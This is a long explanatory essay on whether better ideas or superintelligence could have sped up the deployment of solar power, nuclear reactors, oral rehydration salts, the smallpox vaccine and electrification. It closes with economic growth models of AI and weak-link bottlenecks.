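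Over the whole period, Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed roughly 30% of the increase to research and redesign and 30% to safety inspections and checks that interrupted the work. That leaves about 40% for other problems on site, such as poor management and low morale. Safety rules probably contributed to the other two causes too, so 30% may understate their effect. The containment building's direct cost was only 3 to 4% of a plant's total cost in the first period, so these shares may not apply to the rest of the plant.

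Prefabrication didn't solve the problem. For the latest American plants, Westinghouse designed large steel modules that suppliers would make elsewhere and crews would join on site. But the crews at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and the VC Summer plant in South Carolina still placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. The owners of VC Summer abandoned construction in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

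### South Korea and new reactors in 2026

South Korea's reactor construction costs, by contrast, fell over several decades, according to a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering and colleagues. Korean companies built a few similar designs one after another, often in pairs on the same site, for a single national utility, so experienced crews and suppliers could move on to the next reactor. The companies later led the construction of four reactors in the United Arab Emirates, finished between 2020 and 2024.

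The evidence on costs is weaker for South Korea than for the United States. Eash-Gates and colleagues accept that China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, and faster building usually means lower costs. But they note that independently checked cost figures from these countries are largely missing. Some savings may have come from lax checks, since in 2013 Korean regulators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor cables. Still, costs in France also fell when the same company repeated the same model, and new designs raised them.

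As of 2026, the newest large reactors in the United States were the two at Vogtle, the second of which started commercial operation in 2024. They cost about $35 billion including financing, or roughly $16,000 per kilowatt, against an original estimate of $14 billion. Chinese solar panels cost about $110 per kilowatt, although that excludes installation, and reactors can also run at night. About half of the reactors now under construction worldwide are in China. In Canada, Ontario approved the first of four smaller reactors in 2025, partly because it hopes that repeating one design will make the later ones cheaper.

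### Whether a better designer could have skipped the production

Someone in 1960 who was far better at designing solar panels than anyone alive would already have had much of the necessary science. That year, Hoffman Electronics made cells that converted 14% of sunlight into electricity, nearly twice the efficiency of a typical panel in 1980. The standard way to grow large silicon crystals dates from 1916. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) lists 81 innovations since 1970 that affected the cost of solar power, many of which came from other industries, especially computer chips and electronics.

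One of these innovations was the wire saw, which cuts silicon into thin slices with less waste than the older circular saws. Kavlak and colleagues calculated that it would have lowered the cost of a 1980 panel from $29 to $24 a watt. The idea did not require a large solar market, and a designer who thought of it in 1960 would have saved the industry a lot of money.

The cost equation from 2018 can be used to estimate how far such ideas alone could have lowered the cost of solar panels. The estimate assumes that engineers in 1980 knew everything about the 2012 panel but had to make it under 1980 conditions. The table starts with the real cost in 2012 and removes one advantage at a time, without restoring the earlier ones.

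| Panel and conditions | Cost per watt |
| --- | --- |
| 2012 panel, as actually made | $1.1 |
| Made in a factory of 1980 size | $2.3 |
| Silicon also at its 1980 price | $2.8 |
| Other materials also without the savings from large orders | $3.7 |
| As many faulty panels as in 1980 | $4.7 |
| 1980 panel, as actually made | $29.1 |

The second row uses Kavlak and colleagues' estimate that doubling a factory's output cuts its labour, energy and equipment costs per panel by about 17%. The fourth row uses their assumption that large orders and research contributed equally to the savings on other materials.

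Better design alone would therefore have cut the 1980 cost by about 84%, to roughly its 2001 level. This is strong evidence that ideas matter, but panels would still have cost more than four times as much as they did in 2012. In a sunny place, one watt of panel produces about 1.5 kilowatt-hours a year. Over 25 years, a panel at $4.70 per watt would have supplied electricity at about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, before interest and installation. That is too expensive to replace coal. Reaching the 2012 cost of $1.10 required large factories, and nobody would have built one in 1960 for a product that mainly satellite builders bought.

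The estimate is also generous to the designer, because it assumes that they could work out every detail in advance. Kavlak and colleagues counted as research any change that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, so their 59% includes a great deal of physical work. Early wire saws, for example, were slow, and the thinner slices they cut broke more easily. Engineers had to adjust the speed and tension of the wire, the cutting powder and the fluid that carried it. Until the mid-1990s, the wire and other supplies cost more than those for the old saw. Other borrowed ideas needed similar work. Electronics companies already printed metal contacts onto circuits, but most of their silver pastes didn't suit silicon cells, so solar researchers had to develop new ones.

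A greater intelligence could probably have done this with fewer experiments. It could also have run them on a small test line, which needs funding but not millions of customers. In practice, much of the funding came from companies that expected to sell panels. Kavlak and colleagues think policies to expand the market may have been especially important for adapting borrowed ideas. A government could have paid for the same experiments directly if it had believed in 1960 that they would succeed.

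Some of the resulting knowledge is now built into the manufacturing equipment. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 12 solar panel manufacturing technologies and some of the associated equipment, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *US Extends Tariff Exclusions, China Eyes Export Curbs*. The following month, the American government extended tariff exemptions for 14 kinds of Chinese solar manufacturing equipment. American manufacturers still want the Chinese machines even though American engineers understand very well how a solar cell works.

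The same designer would have had more difficulty with reactors. Westinghouse's cooling system was clever but made containment buildings more expensive, and better drawings don't help a crew that is waiting for tools. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated that automating work on site could cut the cost of a containment building by 34% from its 2017 level, and that stronger materials could cut it by 37%. With either saving, the building would still cost more than it did in 1976.

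The designer might have done best to copy the solar industry and make reactors small enough to build in a factory. Engineers have had this idea for decades, but they can't find out how much it saves until somebody orders enough identical reactors to keep a factory busy. The first few will probably be expensive, and they can't be sold a few watts at a time as the first solar cells were.

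## Oral rehydration and the smallpox vaccine, from discovery to use

Solar panels had to become far cheaper before they could compete with coal. Oral rehydration salts, a packet of sugar and salts to dissolve in clean water, have always been cheap. They can prevent most deaths from diarrhoea for less than a dollar per illness. Yet fewer than half of children with diarrhoea get them, more than 50 years after doctors showed that they work. The delay was even longer for smallpox, which kept spreading for 181 years after the first vaccination.

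### How sugar helps the gut absorb salt and water

Cholera bacteria release a toxin that makes the intestine pour out salt and water, as much as a litre an hour in severe cases. Doctors have known since the 1830s that they need to replace both. William O'Shaughnessy, working in London, measured how much water and salt patients' blood had lost, and Thomas Latta, a Scottish doctor, injected salt water into their veins. In *The History of Intravenous and Oral Rehydration and Maintenance Therapy of Cholera* (2022), David Nalin quotes Latta's account of his first patient. She was close to death, but after six pints she was making jokes. Latta went to rest, her diarrhoea continued, and she died a few hours later because nobody had repeated the injection.

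By the 1960s, doctors could save nearly all cholera patients with intravenous drips. But drips require sterile fluid, needles and trained staff, which were scarce in most places with cholera. Latta had also given patients salt water to drink, but it hadn't helped, because a cholera patient's gut absorbs hardly any salt from plain salt water.

Sugar solves this problem because a protein on the surface of the gut's cells carries glucose into the cell only together with sodium, a component of table salt, and water follows by osmosis. Cholera toxin leaves this protein intact. Too much sugar, however, makes the solution so concentrated that it draws water out of the body into the gut. Today's standard packet contains equal numbers of glucose and sodium particles and makes a drink slightly more dilute than blood.

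According to *The forgotten pandemic*, Robert Crane showed in 1962 that the gut needs sodium to absorb glucose. Around the same time, Robert Phillips, a US Navy doctor in Taiwan, discovered the effect in cholera patients almost by accident. He had added glucose to a salt solution just to test how the gut would respond to a more concentrated liquid.

Phillips hoped that enough sugar would stop the diarrhoea altogether, so he sent a team to the Philippines to test a very strong solution. Five of about 30 patients died. An observer blamed too much fluid, since the patients were also on drips. Nalin suspects the strong solution drew water into their intestines. Phillips decided that oral treatment would never be safe and resisted further trials for several years.

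David Sachar, an American doctor in Dhaka, revived the idea in 1966. *The frog skin that saved fifty million lives* (Sachar and Hirschhorn, 2019) describes how he adapted a method for measuring voltages across frog skin. Sodium carries an electric charge, so its movement through the gut wall changes the voltage. When Sachar added glucose, the voltage rose even in patients at the height of their illness, which meant they could still absorb sodium. Norbert Hirschhorn's team in Dhaka and another in Calcutta then pumped sugar and salt solutions into patients through tubes and found that the patients absorbed them.

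In spring 1968 Nalin and Richard Cash tested a more modest treatment than the one Phillips had wanted. They let the diarrhoea run its course and had patients drink as much as they lost. This reduced the need for intravenous fluid by about 80%.

The history of this discovery supports the scarcity claim. Sugar, salt and O'Shaughnessy's measurements were all available in 1832, so for more than a century the missing piece was mostly an idea. H. N. Chatterjee came close in 1953, when he reported in The Lancet that he had treated mild cholera in Calcutta with a drink of glucose and salt. Nalin dismisses this report because Chatterjee didn't measure how much fluid patients absorbed, though Nalin has a personal stake in who gets the credit. Better reasoning might also have saved the years lost after the Philippine trial. But no theory before about 1960 predicted that sugar would help, so somebody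 would still have had to try it on patients.

### From the refugee camps to the present

In 1971 millions of people fled the war in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, and cholera broke out in the refugee camps. *Dr. Dilip Mahalanabis (1934-2022)* describes a camp at Bangaon in India that held about 350,000 people by mid-June. When intravenous fluid ran short, Mahalanabis gave oral rehydration solution on a large scale and let people without medical training administer it.

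His team reported the results in *Oral fluid therapy of cholera among Bangladesh refugees*. Of 3,703 patients, 3.6% died. In a special demonstration unit that treated 1,190 of them, 1% died. The worst cases first received whatever intravenous fluid was available, and the team had no comparison group, so *From Cholera to Burns* goes too far when it credits oral treatment alone with cutting deaths from about 40% to 3%. Still, the death rate was remarkably low for a crowded camp, and the results showed that patients' families could give the treatment.

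Diarrhoea still killed about 374,000 children under five in 2024, according to *Market update* (2026) from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. UNICEF recommends oral rehydration salts together with zinc tablets, which make the illness shorter and milder. It estimates that giving both to every child with diarrhoea could prevent up to 93% of deaths from the illness, but only 22% of these children receive both.

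More children get the salts without zinc, but progress has been slow. UNICEF's *Diarrhoea remains a leading killer of young children* reports that the share in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 34% in 2012 to 40% in 2022. At that pace, it would reach 70% in about 2072. Death rates have fallen much faster. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) reports a 75% decline in deaths from diarrhoea since 2000 among children aged 1 to 59 months. Cleaner water, better nutrition and vaccines against rotavirus, a common cause of diarrhoea, probably contributed.

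Lack of money explains less of the gap than one might expect. Worldwide, 42% of children with diarrhoea in the poorest fifth of households got the salts in 2022, compared with 48% in the richest fifth. Children have about 1.7 billion episodes of diarrhoea a year, so at less than a dollar per episode, salts for every episode would cost under $1.7 billion. The US government agreed to pay almost as much for Moderna's first 100 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Delivering the packets to families would cost extra, and the low price is also a problem because manufacturers and shops earn little from selling the salts.

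Some poor countries treat a much larger share of children with oral rehydration therapy than others. In Our World in Data's *Many children who could benefit from oral rehydration therapy for diarrhea*, the share of children with diarrhea who receive it ranges from 17% in Chad to 85% in Sierra Leone, which made treatment free for children.

### Why health providers in India did not prescribe the salts

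Most health providers in developing countries know that the salts save lives, but few prescribe them. Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024), in *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?*, tested three possible explanations: providers think patients don't want the salts, they prefer to sell antibiotics for nearly twice the profit, or they have run out of stock.

The researchers sent actors to 2,282 private providers in 253 towns in the Indian states of Karnataka and Bihar. Each actor claimed to have a two-year-old at home with diarrhoea. The providers did not know which visitor was an actor, and the researchers chose at random which of four scripts each provider would hear:

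- The actor asked for rehydration salts (572 visits).
- The actor asked for antibiotics (569 visits).
- The actor had no preference and bought whatever the provider recommended (560 visits).
- The actor had no preference but wanted only advice, because an uncle with a drug shop would supply the medicine for free (581 visits).

The last script removed the provider's financial reason to recommend a more expensive drug. Separately, the researchers gave a free six-week supply of salts to providers in half of the towns, also chosen at random. They counted a visit as a success if the provider handed over the salts or prescribed them.

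When actors expressed no preference, 28% of providers gave or prescribed the salts, compared with 55% when actors asked for them. The researchers then used surveys of providers and households to estimate how common each barrier was, because a rare barrier explains little even if its effect is large.

| Explanation | Increase in prescribing when researchers removed the barrier | Share of under-prescription explained |
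| --- | --- | --- |
| Providers think patients don't want the salts | 27 percentage points | 42% |
| Salts are out of stock | 7 points on average, 17 in clinics that sell medicine | 6% |
| Other medicines are more profitable | None on average, 9 points at pharmacies | 5% |

Providers thought that only 18% of their patients wanted the salts. In the household surveys, the salts were the most popular treatment.

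The three explanations may be harder to separate than the table suggests. The trial's registration, *What Drives Poor Care for Child Diarrhea?* (2021), cites an earlier survey in another Indian state, in which providers often said they did not stock the salts because demand was low. Mistaken beliefs about patients may therefore also cause some of the shortages. The results also come from private providers in two states, and supply may matter much more in a country like Chad.

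So the providers did lack knowledge, but about patients rather than medicine. Reasoning about cholera could not have revealed what parents in Bihar wanted. Someone had to ask them, which counts as a new measurement, although a very inexpensive one. Greater intelligence could have led someone to run this experiment decades earlier. The providers could also have asked each parent, but most apparently didn't.

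Correcting the mistake would reduce under-prescription a lot but wouldn't end it. Even when actors asked for the salts, 45% of providers neither gave nor prescribed them. The three explanations together account for only about half of the under-prescription, and researchers still have to identify the other barriers, as Sharon Reynolds noted for the US National Institutes of Health.

### Why smallpox outlived its vaccine

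In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that infection with cowpox, a mild disease, protected people from smallpox. Within five years he predicted that vaccination would eradicate smallpox. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not declare it eradicated until 1980. Crawford (2019) estimates that smallpox killed at least 300 million people in the 20th century.

For the first 150 years, use of the smallpox vaccine was limited partly because the liquid spoiled within a day or two in warm weather. In 1803 a Spanish expedition carried it across the Atlantic by infecting 22 orphan boys with cowpox, a few at a time, so that there was always a fresh sore to take material from. Refrigerators later solved this problem for rich countries, and the last American case of smallpox was in 1949. In the late 1940s Leslie Collier, a British scientist, developed a way to freeze-dry the vaccine into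 a powder that withstood tropical heat.

The powder made eradication possible, but governments took almost 20 years to fund it properly. WHO's head proposed a global campaign in 1953, and member states rejected it. The Soviet Union proposed it again in 1958, when smallpox was still endemic in 59 countries and territories, according to EBSCO. The following year, WHO started a programme that aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of people in these places. Each country had to run its own campaign with only technical help from WHO, and many couldn't afford to.

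In 1966 WHO's members approved a dedicated budget for smallpox eradication by two votes. The historian Erez Manela, in an article republished by Bunk, describes the campaign that began in 1967 as the first to be "actually funded and staffed". Smallpox was then killing about two million people a year. If governments had funded the same campaign nine years earlier, when the Soviet Union proposed it, they might have saved around 18 million lives. This estimate assumes the campaign would have worked equally well without the techniques developed in the 1960s.

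One of these was a two-pronged needle, which the American microbiologist Benjamin Rubin made from the eye of a sewing-machine needle. It held a drop of vaccine between its prongs, and the vaccinator pricked the skin with it about 15 times. A thousand needles cost $5, and health workers could boil and reuse them. Each vaccination used about a quarter as much vaccine as before.

The other was a better strategy. In a population with no immunity, a person with smallpox infects roughly five others. If 80% of people are immune, that falls to one, and the outbreak stops growing:

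people infected by each patient = 5 × (1 − share immune)

Outbreaks continued in places where immunity was far below the national average. Late in 1966, William Foege, an American doctor in Nigeria, was short of vaccine and used what he had on people near known cases. This became ring vaccination, in which health workers find each patient and vaccinate everyone the patient may have infected, then those people's contacts.

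The formula shows why this works. If only 60% of people are immune, each patient infects two others. Health workers then have to prevent just over half of these infections for the disease to die out, even with 40% of people still unprotected. Smallpox suited this method unusually well because patients had an obvious rash, they rarely infected anyone before they became ill, and the vaccine could protect people even a few days after exposure.

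Finding the patients still took enormous work. In 1974 an epidemic in India infected 188,000 people and killed 31,000, with most of the remaining transmission in Bihar, Uttar Pradesh and West Bengal. More than 100,000 health workers searched for cases from house to house, and India had its last case the following year. The campaign also needed Cold War rivals to cooperate, since the United States provided much of the money and the Soviet Union most of the vaccine. Local people had to agree too, from emirs in northern Nigeria to villagers in Uttar Pradesh. The world's last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

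Rich countries had a selfish reason to pay for eradication. A speaker in Carnegie Council's *Smallpox--the Death of a Disease* recalled that the United States required vaccination for schoolchildren until 1972, 23 years after its last case, because it feared that travellers would bring the disease back. Eradication made that spending on vaccination unnecessary. The whole campaign from 1967 cost about $300 million, and the affected countries paid around two-thirds of it.

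### Whether better ideas could have sped up delivery

A lack of ideas partly held back the smallpox campaign before 1967. A blacksmith in 1800 could have made a forked vaccination needle, and the English town of Leicester was already controlling smallpox in the 1870s by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. A superintelligence advising WHO in 1959 might have recommended both. The campaign would still have needed a budget and tens of thousands of people to go door to door, but the advice could have helped the same number of vaccinators and doses protect more people.

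Good ideas have also improved the delivery of rehydration salts. In the 1980s the Bangladeshi organisation BRAC sent workers door to door to teach mothers to make the solution at home, eventually reaching more than twelve million families, according to Think Global Health. BRAC paid these workers based on how much the mothers remembered. Egypt combined local manufacturing with training, rehydration corners in clinics and television advertisements, and Sachar and Hirschhorn credit the programme with a sharp fall in child deaths. Other governments could have copied these ideas, which are now about 40 years old, so their slow spread suggests that a lack of good ideas is no longer the main obstacle.

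Amodei is more optimistic about distributing health measures than about economic growth in poor countries. He argues that eradication campaigns benefit from intelligence because they rely on mathematical models of epidemics, and he expects AI to improve the models and the logistics. He also notes that some health charities achieve far more than others, so better spending choices could save many lives without extra money.

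His best argument is that some inventions make delivery easier. People need malaria treatment every time they catch the disease, whereas a single-dose vaccine would need to reach each person only once. The malaria vaccines in use today require about four doses. An even simpler option might be to release mosquitoes carrying a bacterium that stops them from transmitting a disease, or to wipe out the mosquitoes with genetic engineering. A few organisations could do this without treating millions of people individually.

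Smallpox has been eradicated and diarrhoea has not, partly because a smallpox vaccination protected people for years and everyone could stop vaccinating once the disease had disappeared. Rehydration salts have to be available every time a child gets diarrhoea, for as long as the disease exists. A cheap vaccine against all the main causes of diarrhoea would be a better invention than slightly improved salts. AI might help design one, but it would still have to go through clinical trials.

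Amodei thinks perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. The smallpox campaign took ten years once it had money, so that pace is possible for a vaccine with strong international support. Rehydration salts have spread much more slowly. Even a good vaccine and an organised campaign may not be enough. The global polio campaign began in 1988 with the goal of eradicating the disease by 2000, but fighting and distrust kept vaccinators away from children in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. Amodei acknowledges such obstacles, including corruption and people's suspicion of treatments that work, and says success would require a huge effort in philanthropy and political advocacy.

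### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Deployment can also decline. In 2025 the United States closed its foreign aid agency, USAID, and cancelled most of its programmes, while several European governments also cut aid. Global health funding fell steeply, according to Devex's *Child deaths rise in historic reversal, Gates Foundation reveals* (2025). Clinics had less money to treat diarrhoea and malaria, although doctors knew as much about treating them as they had the year before.

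The Gates Foundation projected that deaths of children under five would rise from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase this century. In The Lancet, Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated that the American aid cuts could cause 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. They based this on how death rates had varied with USAID spending since 2001, so some of the improvement they attributed to aid may have had other causes. Their figure for children implies roughly 750,000 extra deaths a year from 2025 to 2030, three to four times the increase the Gates Foundation projected for 2025.

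Nobody has yet measured how many children died because of the cuts. The latest United Nations estimate, in UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), is 4.9 million child deaths in 2024, before the cuts. It uses different methods from the Gates Foundation's estimate, so the two totals aren't comparable. UNICEF also found that the decline in child mortality had slowed by more than 60% since 2015, so some of the lack of progress since then has causes other than the cuts.

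allAfrica's *Global Childhood Immunization Coverage Inches Forward Despite Conflict and Hesitancy* reports that the share of infants who received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose by one percentage point in 2025, to 85%. This early result is better than the projections might suggest. Routine vaccination may have been easier to protect than other services because many governments pay for part of it and order doses in advance. Rehydration salts are probably more vulnerable, because they have no dedicated global fund and UNICEF describes donor funding for them as volatile.

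In March 2026 UNICEF's director, Catherine Russell, warned of further budget cuts. Earlier cuts have made the effects of reduced funding harder to measure. The United States used to pay for the household surveys that show how many children in countries such as Chad and Sierra Leone receive rehydration salts, but it ended that funding in February 2025. Other donors have since funded only some of the work.

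## Electricity, computers and AI in the wider economy

Unlike rehydration salts, which treat a single kind of illness, electricity and computers can improve almost every kind of work. Even so, American factories gained little from electricity for about 40 years, and the country's growth rate stayed roughly the same through half a century of rapid improvement in computers. Many economists see this as the bottleneck problem from Benjamin Jones's model of research, applied to a whole economy. If they are right, even a superintelligence might make people only modestly richer at first, unless it could also do the physical work.

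### Rebuilding factories for electric motors

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reported that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. They took roughly another two decades to reach half.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Every machine had to stand near a shaft, so owners often spread the work over several floors to keep the shafts short. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn the existing shafts. This saved some fuel, but the factory otherwise worked as before.

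The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order they were used, put everything on one floor, and stop one machine without affecting the others. The new layout usually required a new building. The owner of a steam-powered factory that still worked had little reason to tear it down, so fast-growing industries, which were building new factories anyway, switched first. Electricity also had to become cheaper, which required large power stations and regional grids.

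In the 1920s, productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the decade before. David linked roughly half of this acceleration to the spread of electric motors. The link is statistical, and other changes in the same factories may have contributed.

Engineers were already discussing the advantages of separate motors in the 1890s, so the 40-year delay was not due to a missing idea. Better engineers might have worked out the new layouts sooner and persuaded more owners to try them. But most of the delay probably came from the time old buildings took to wear out and the money needed for new ones, which better engineers could not have changed.

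Countries often start using a technology long after it is invented. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that this delay averaged 45 years. It was well over a century for steamships and motor ships but only about 15 years for personal computers, and newer technologies generally spread faster. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the income differences between countries.

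AI's adoption lag may be very short because most offices need no new wiring to use it, but the gains could still take a long time to arrive. The United States had power stations almost as soon as any country did, yet its factories took decades to benefit from electricity.

### Fifty years of better computers

Stanford growth economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s. Over the same period, income per person in the United States kept growing by about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. At that rate, income multiplies by about 2.7 in 50 years.

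Computers could have achieved a lot even though the growth rate stayed steady. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that the country may have needed all the great inventions since 1870 just to keep growing at 2%. This fits the finding by Bloom and colleagues that new ideas take steadily more effort. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites estimates that information technology added up to one percentage point to annual growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. That is about half of normal growth, a lot for one technology, but computers themselves were improving by about 40% a year.

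Computers' share of American business income is more direct evidence of a bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that this share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Businesses bought far more computing power, but its price fell even faster. By the reasoning that Whitfill and Wu applied to AI laboratories, the falling share suggests that computers and other inputs are complements.

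AI could still affect growth differently from earlier computers. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare three older inventions. The light bulb raised output per hour as it spread, but stopped adding to growth once everyone had it. The electric dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, the dynamo because it led to many further inventions and the microscope because it helped scientists make discoveries. AI might resemble all three, and the models below differ mainly in how much growth they predict from its help with discoveries.

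### How weak links limit total output

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti treat the economy as a large set of tasks, all of which are necessary. Machines or people can do each task, and a business uses whichever is cheaper. In symbols:

Y = Z × [∫ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Yᵢ = aᵢKᵢ + bᵢLᵢ

The first line combines the output of each task, Yᵢ, into total output, Y. The weight αᵢ measures the task's importance, and Z covers improvements that help all tasks equally. In the second line, Kᵢ is the amount of machinery working on the task, Lᵢ is the amount of labour, and aᵢ and bᵢ are their respective productivities. Machines and people can replace each other completely within a task because their contributions are added together.

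Different tasks cannot replace each other so easily. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between them, σ (sigma), at 0.3. Because this is below one, every task is a potential weak link, and total output stays finite even if output from some tasks is unlimited. Aghion, Jones and Jones made the same point in an earlier paper, arguing that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

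Suppose that one group of tasks earns a share s of all income, and machines become infinitely productive at it while nothing else changes. Total output then grows by this factor:

gain = [1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. If the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. If the elasticity is 0.3, the gain would be only 0.9%.

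Many people in the AI industry find this absurdly low, partly because they have in mind software that can do more than today's. The formula assumes that unlimited software does only what software does now. If it could also handle legal work, accounting and design, s would be much larger. Jones and Tonetti therefore also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. Output would still rise by less than a fifth.

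That calculation assumes that the amount of other work stays the same, but lawyers and accountants replaced by AI could move into other jobs. If they and their equipment were as productive in the remaining tasks as the people already doing them, output could rise by almost 80%. That is an upper limit, because few accountants would be as good at electrical work as existing electricians. Much of the gain would depend on how quickly people changed jobs.

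### What automation contributed after 1950

Jones and Tonetti used the same model to measure how important automation has been. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They calculate that if machines had improved just as fast but never taken over new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of economic growth that additional workers and equipment don't explain) would not have happened.

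In the model, the gain from switching a task from people to machines comes only after the switch, because a business switches when both cost the same. Machines are estimated to improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of work, so the task keeps getting cheaper once machines do it. But if machines had been confined to the tasks they did in 1950, the other tasks would soon have held the economy back, however good the machines became.

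The 87% figure is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti had no historical data on which tasks machines did, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks and estimate how far businesses had automated each one. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The lost growth also depends on the elasticity. It would be at least 57% at an elasticity of 0.1, and at 0.5 it would be 134%, which means that productivity would have declined.

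### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In the first of their two main simulations, AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

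| | AI continues the past | All machines improve like computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Effect on income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

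These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper. By May, the second simulation projected faster growth, while the first had hardly changed. In Charles Jones's slides for a talk, the second simulation's highest labelled growth rate was 13.0% instead of 9.6%. The blog Bayesian Investor dates the 13.0% rate to 2040.

Infinite income is impossible, and the result only means that the model stops working as growth explodes. More surprisingly, even when machines improve at the pace of computers, the explosion comes decades after the simulation starts, because people still do a shrinking set of necessary tasks. In the first simulation, it hardly matters for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do 97% of tasks or all of them.

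Growth explodes when the strength of the feedback is above 1, much as it does with the number r in AI research. The strength is 0.95 in the first simulation, which continues past trends, so a slightly higher estimate would make even that simulation explosive. In the second simulation it is 2.06, and growth starts at about twice the actual American rate. The second simulation is better read as an example of how fast a weak-link economy could accelerate than as a reliable forecast of dates.

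### Why returns to intelligence might level off

Kording and Marinescu, an AI researcher and an economist, divide the economy differently. They put all work that could be done remotely in an intelligence sector, and all work that requires a body or a machine on the spot in a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching are therefore physical, although they take a lot of thought. AI could write excellent teaching materials, but a class of young children would still need a classroom and an adult.

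They combine physical output, P, and intelligence output, I, in this way:

Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ (tau) is the weight of physical work and ρ (rho) determines the elasticity, which is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, I^ρ shrinks towards zero as intelligence grows, and output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ) × P. Near this ceiling, only more physical output can raise total output much further. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation, a precise version of the claim that marginal returns to intelligence decline.

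They expect intelligence to reach this ceiling because AI is improving much faster than anything physical. Prices support this view. By their figures, the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. The price of using language models has already fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to a paper by Mert Demirer and colleagues summarised in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online* (Taylor, 2026). But a robot's price doesn't reflect what it can do, and better AI could make the same robot useful for many more jobs.

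The model's numbers vary in quality:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of workers in physical jobs | 30% | Measured in a 2023 survey of American jobs |
| Elasticity between people and equipment in physical work | 0.6 | Estimated for American manufacturing |
| Elasticity between different intelligence tasks | 2.2 | Borrowed from estimates for similar physical goods |
| Returns to scale in intelligence work | 0.94 | Estimated for professional services |
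| Elasticity between physical work and intelligence | 0.6 | Assumed, by analogy with manufacturing |
| Weight of physical work in total output | 0.2 | Chosen to produce an example in which wages rise, then fall |
| Weight of equipment in physical work | 0.7 | Chosen for the same reason |
| Initial amount of AI | 9 | Chosen so that AI is abundant |

The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between physical work and intelligence, which Kording and Marinescu acknowledge nobody has measured directly. In one simulation, AI doubles every six months and takes over all intelligence tasks within five years. Wages rise quickly, then level off. In another, with the elasticity raised to 1.33, wages in the long run rise for as long as AI keeps growing.

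These simulations also hold the amount of physical equipment fixed. A richer society would build more equipment, so its output would not stop at the ceiling. The model shows that intelligence alone can't raise output forever, but it does not establish how much intelligence could speed up the growth of everything else.

### If robots do the physical work as well

Weak links slow growth in these models mainly because human labour improves slowly and nobody can manufacture more of it. If AI and robots could do every task, this limit would disappear. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity would then hardly matter, and expects robots to match typical workers at general physical labour around 2030. On that view, growth could reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

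Jones and Tonetti name several tasks that people will probably still do for decades, such as rewiring an old building or looking after a confused dementia patient at night. Bayesian Investor replies that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what general-purpose AI can do. Earlier machines each learned one job, whereas a robot that can learn any job could take over many of the remaining tasks at about the same time. This is a strong objection to extrapolating from the past, but Bayesian Investor's date for the change is less well supported because it assumes that progress on cognitive benchmarks will carry over to physical work.

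Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects instead that Jones and Tonetti's model assumes a new idea improves machines at all tasks in the same proportion. Companies would actually aim their research at the bottlenecks, because removing those pays best. Coey also notes that the model doesn't separate research on AI from other research, so it can't represent AI improving itself. Both omissions make growth in the model slower than it might be, but nobody has yet built a version that shows by how much.

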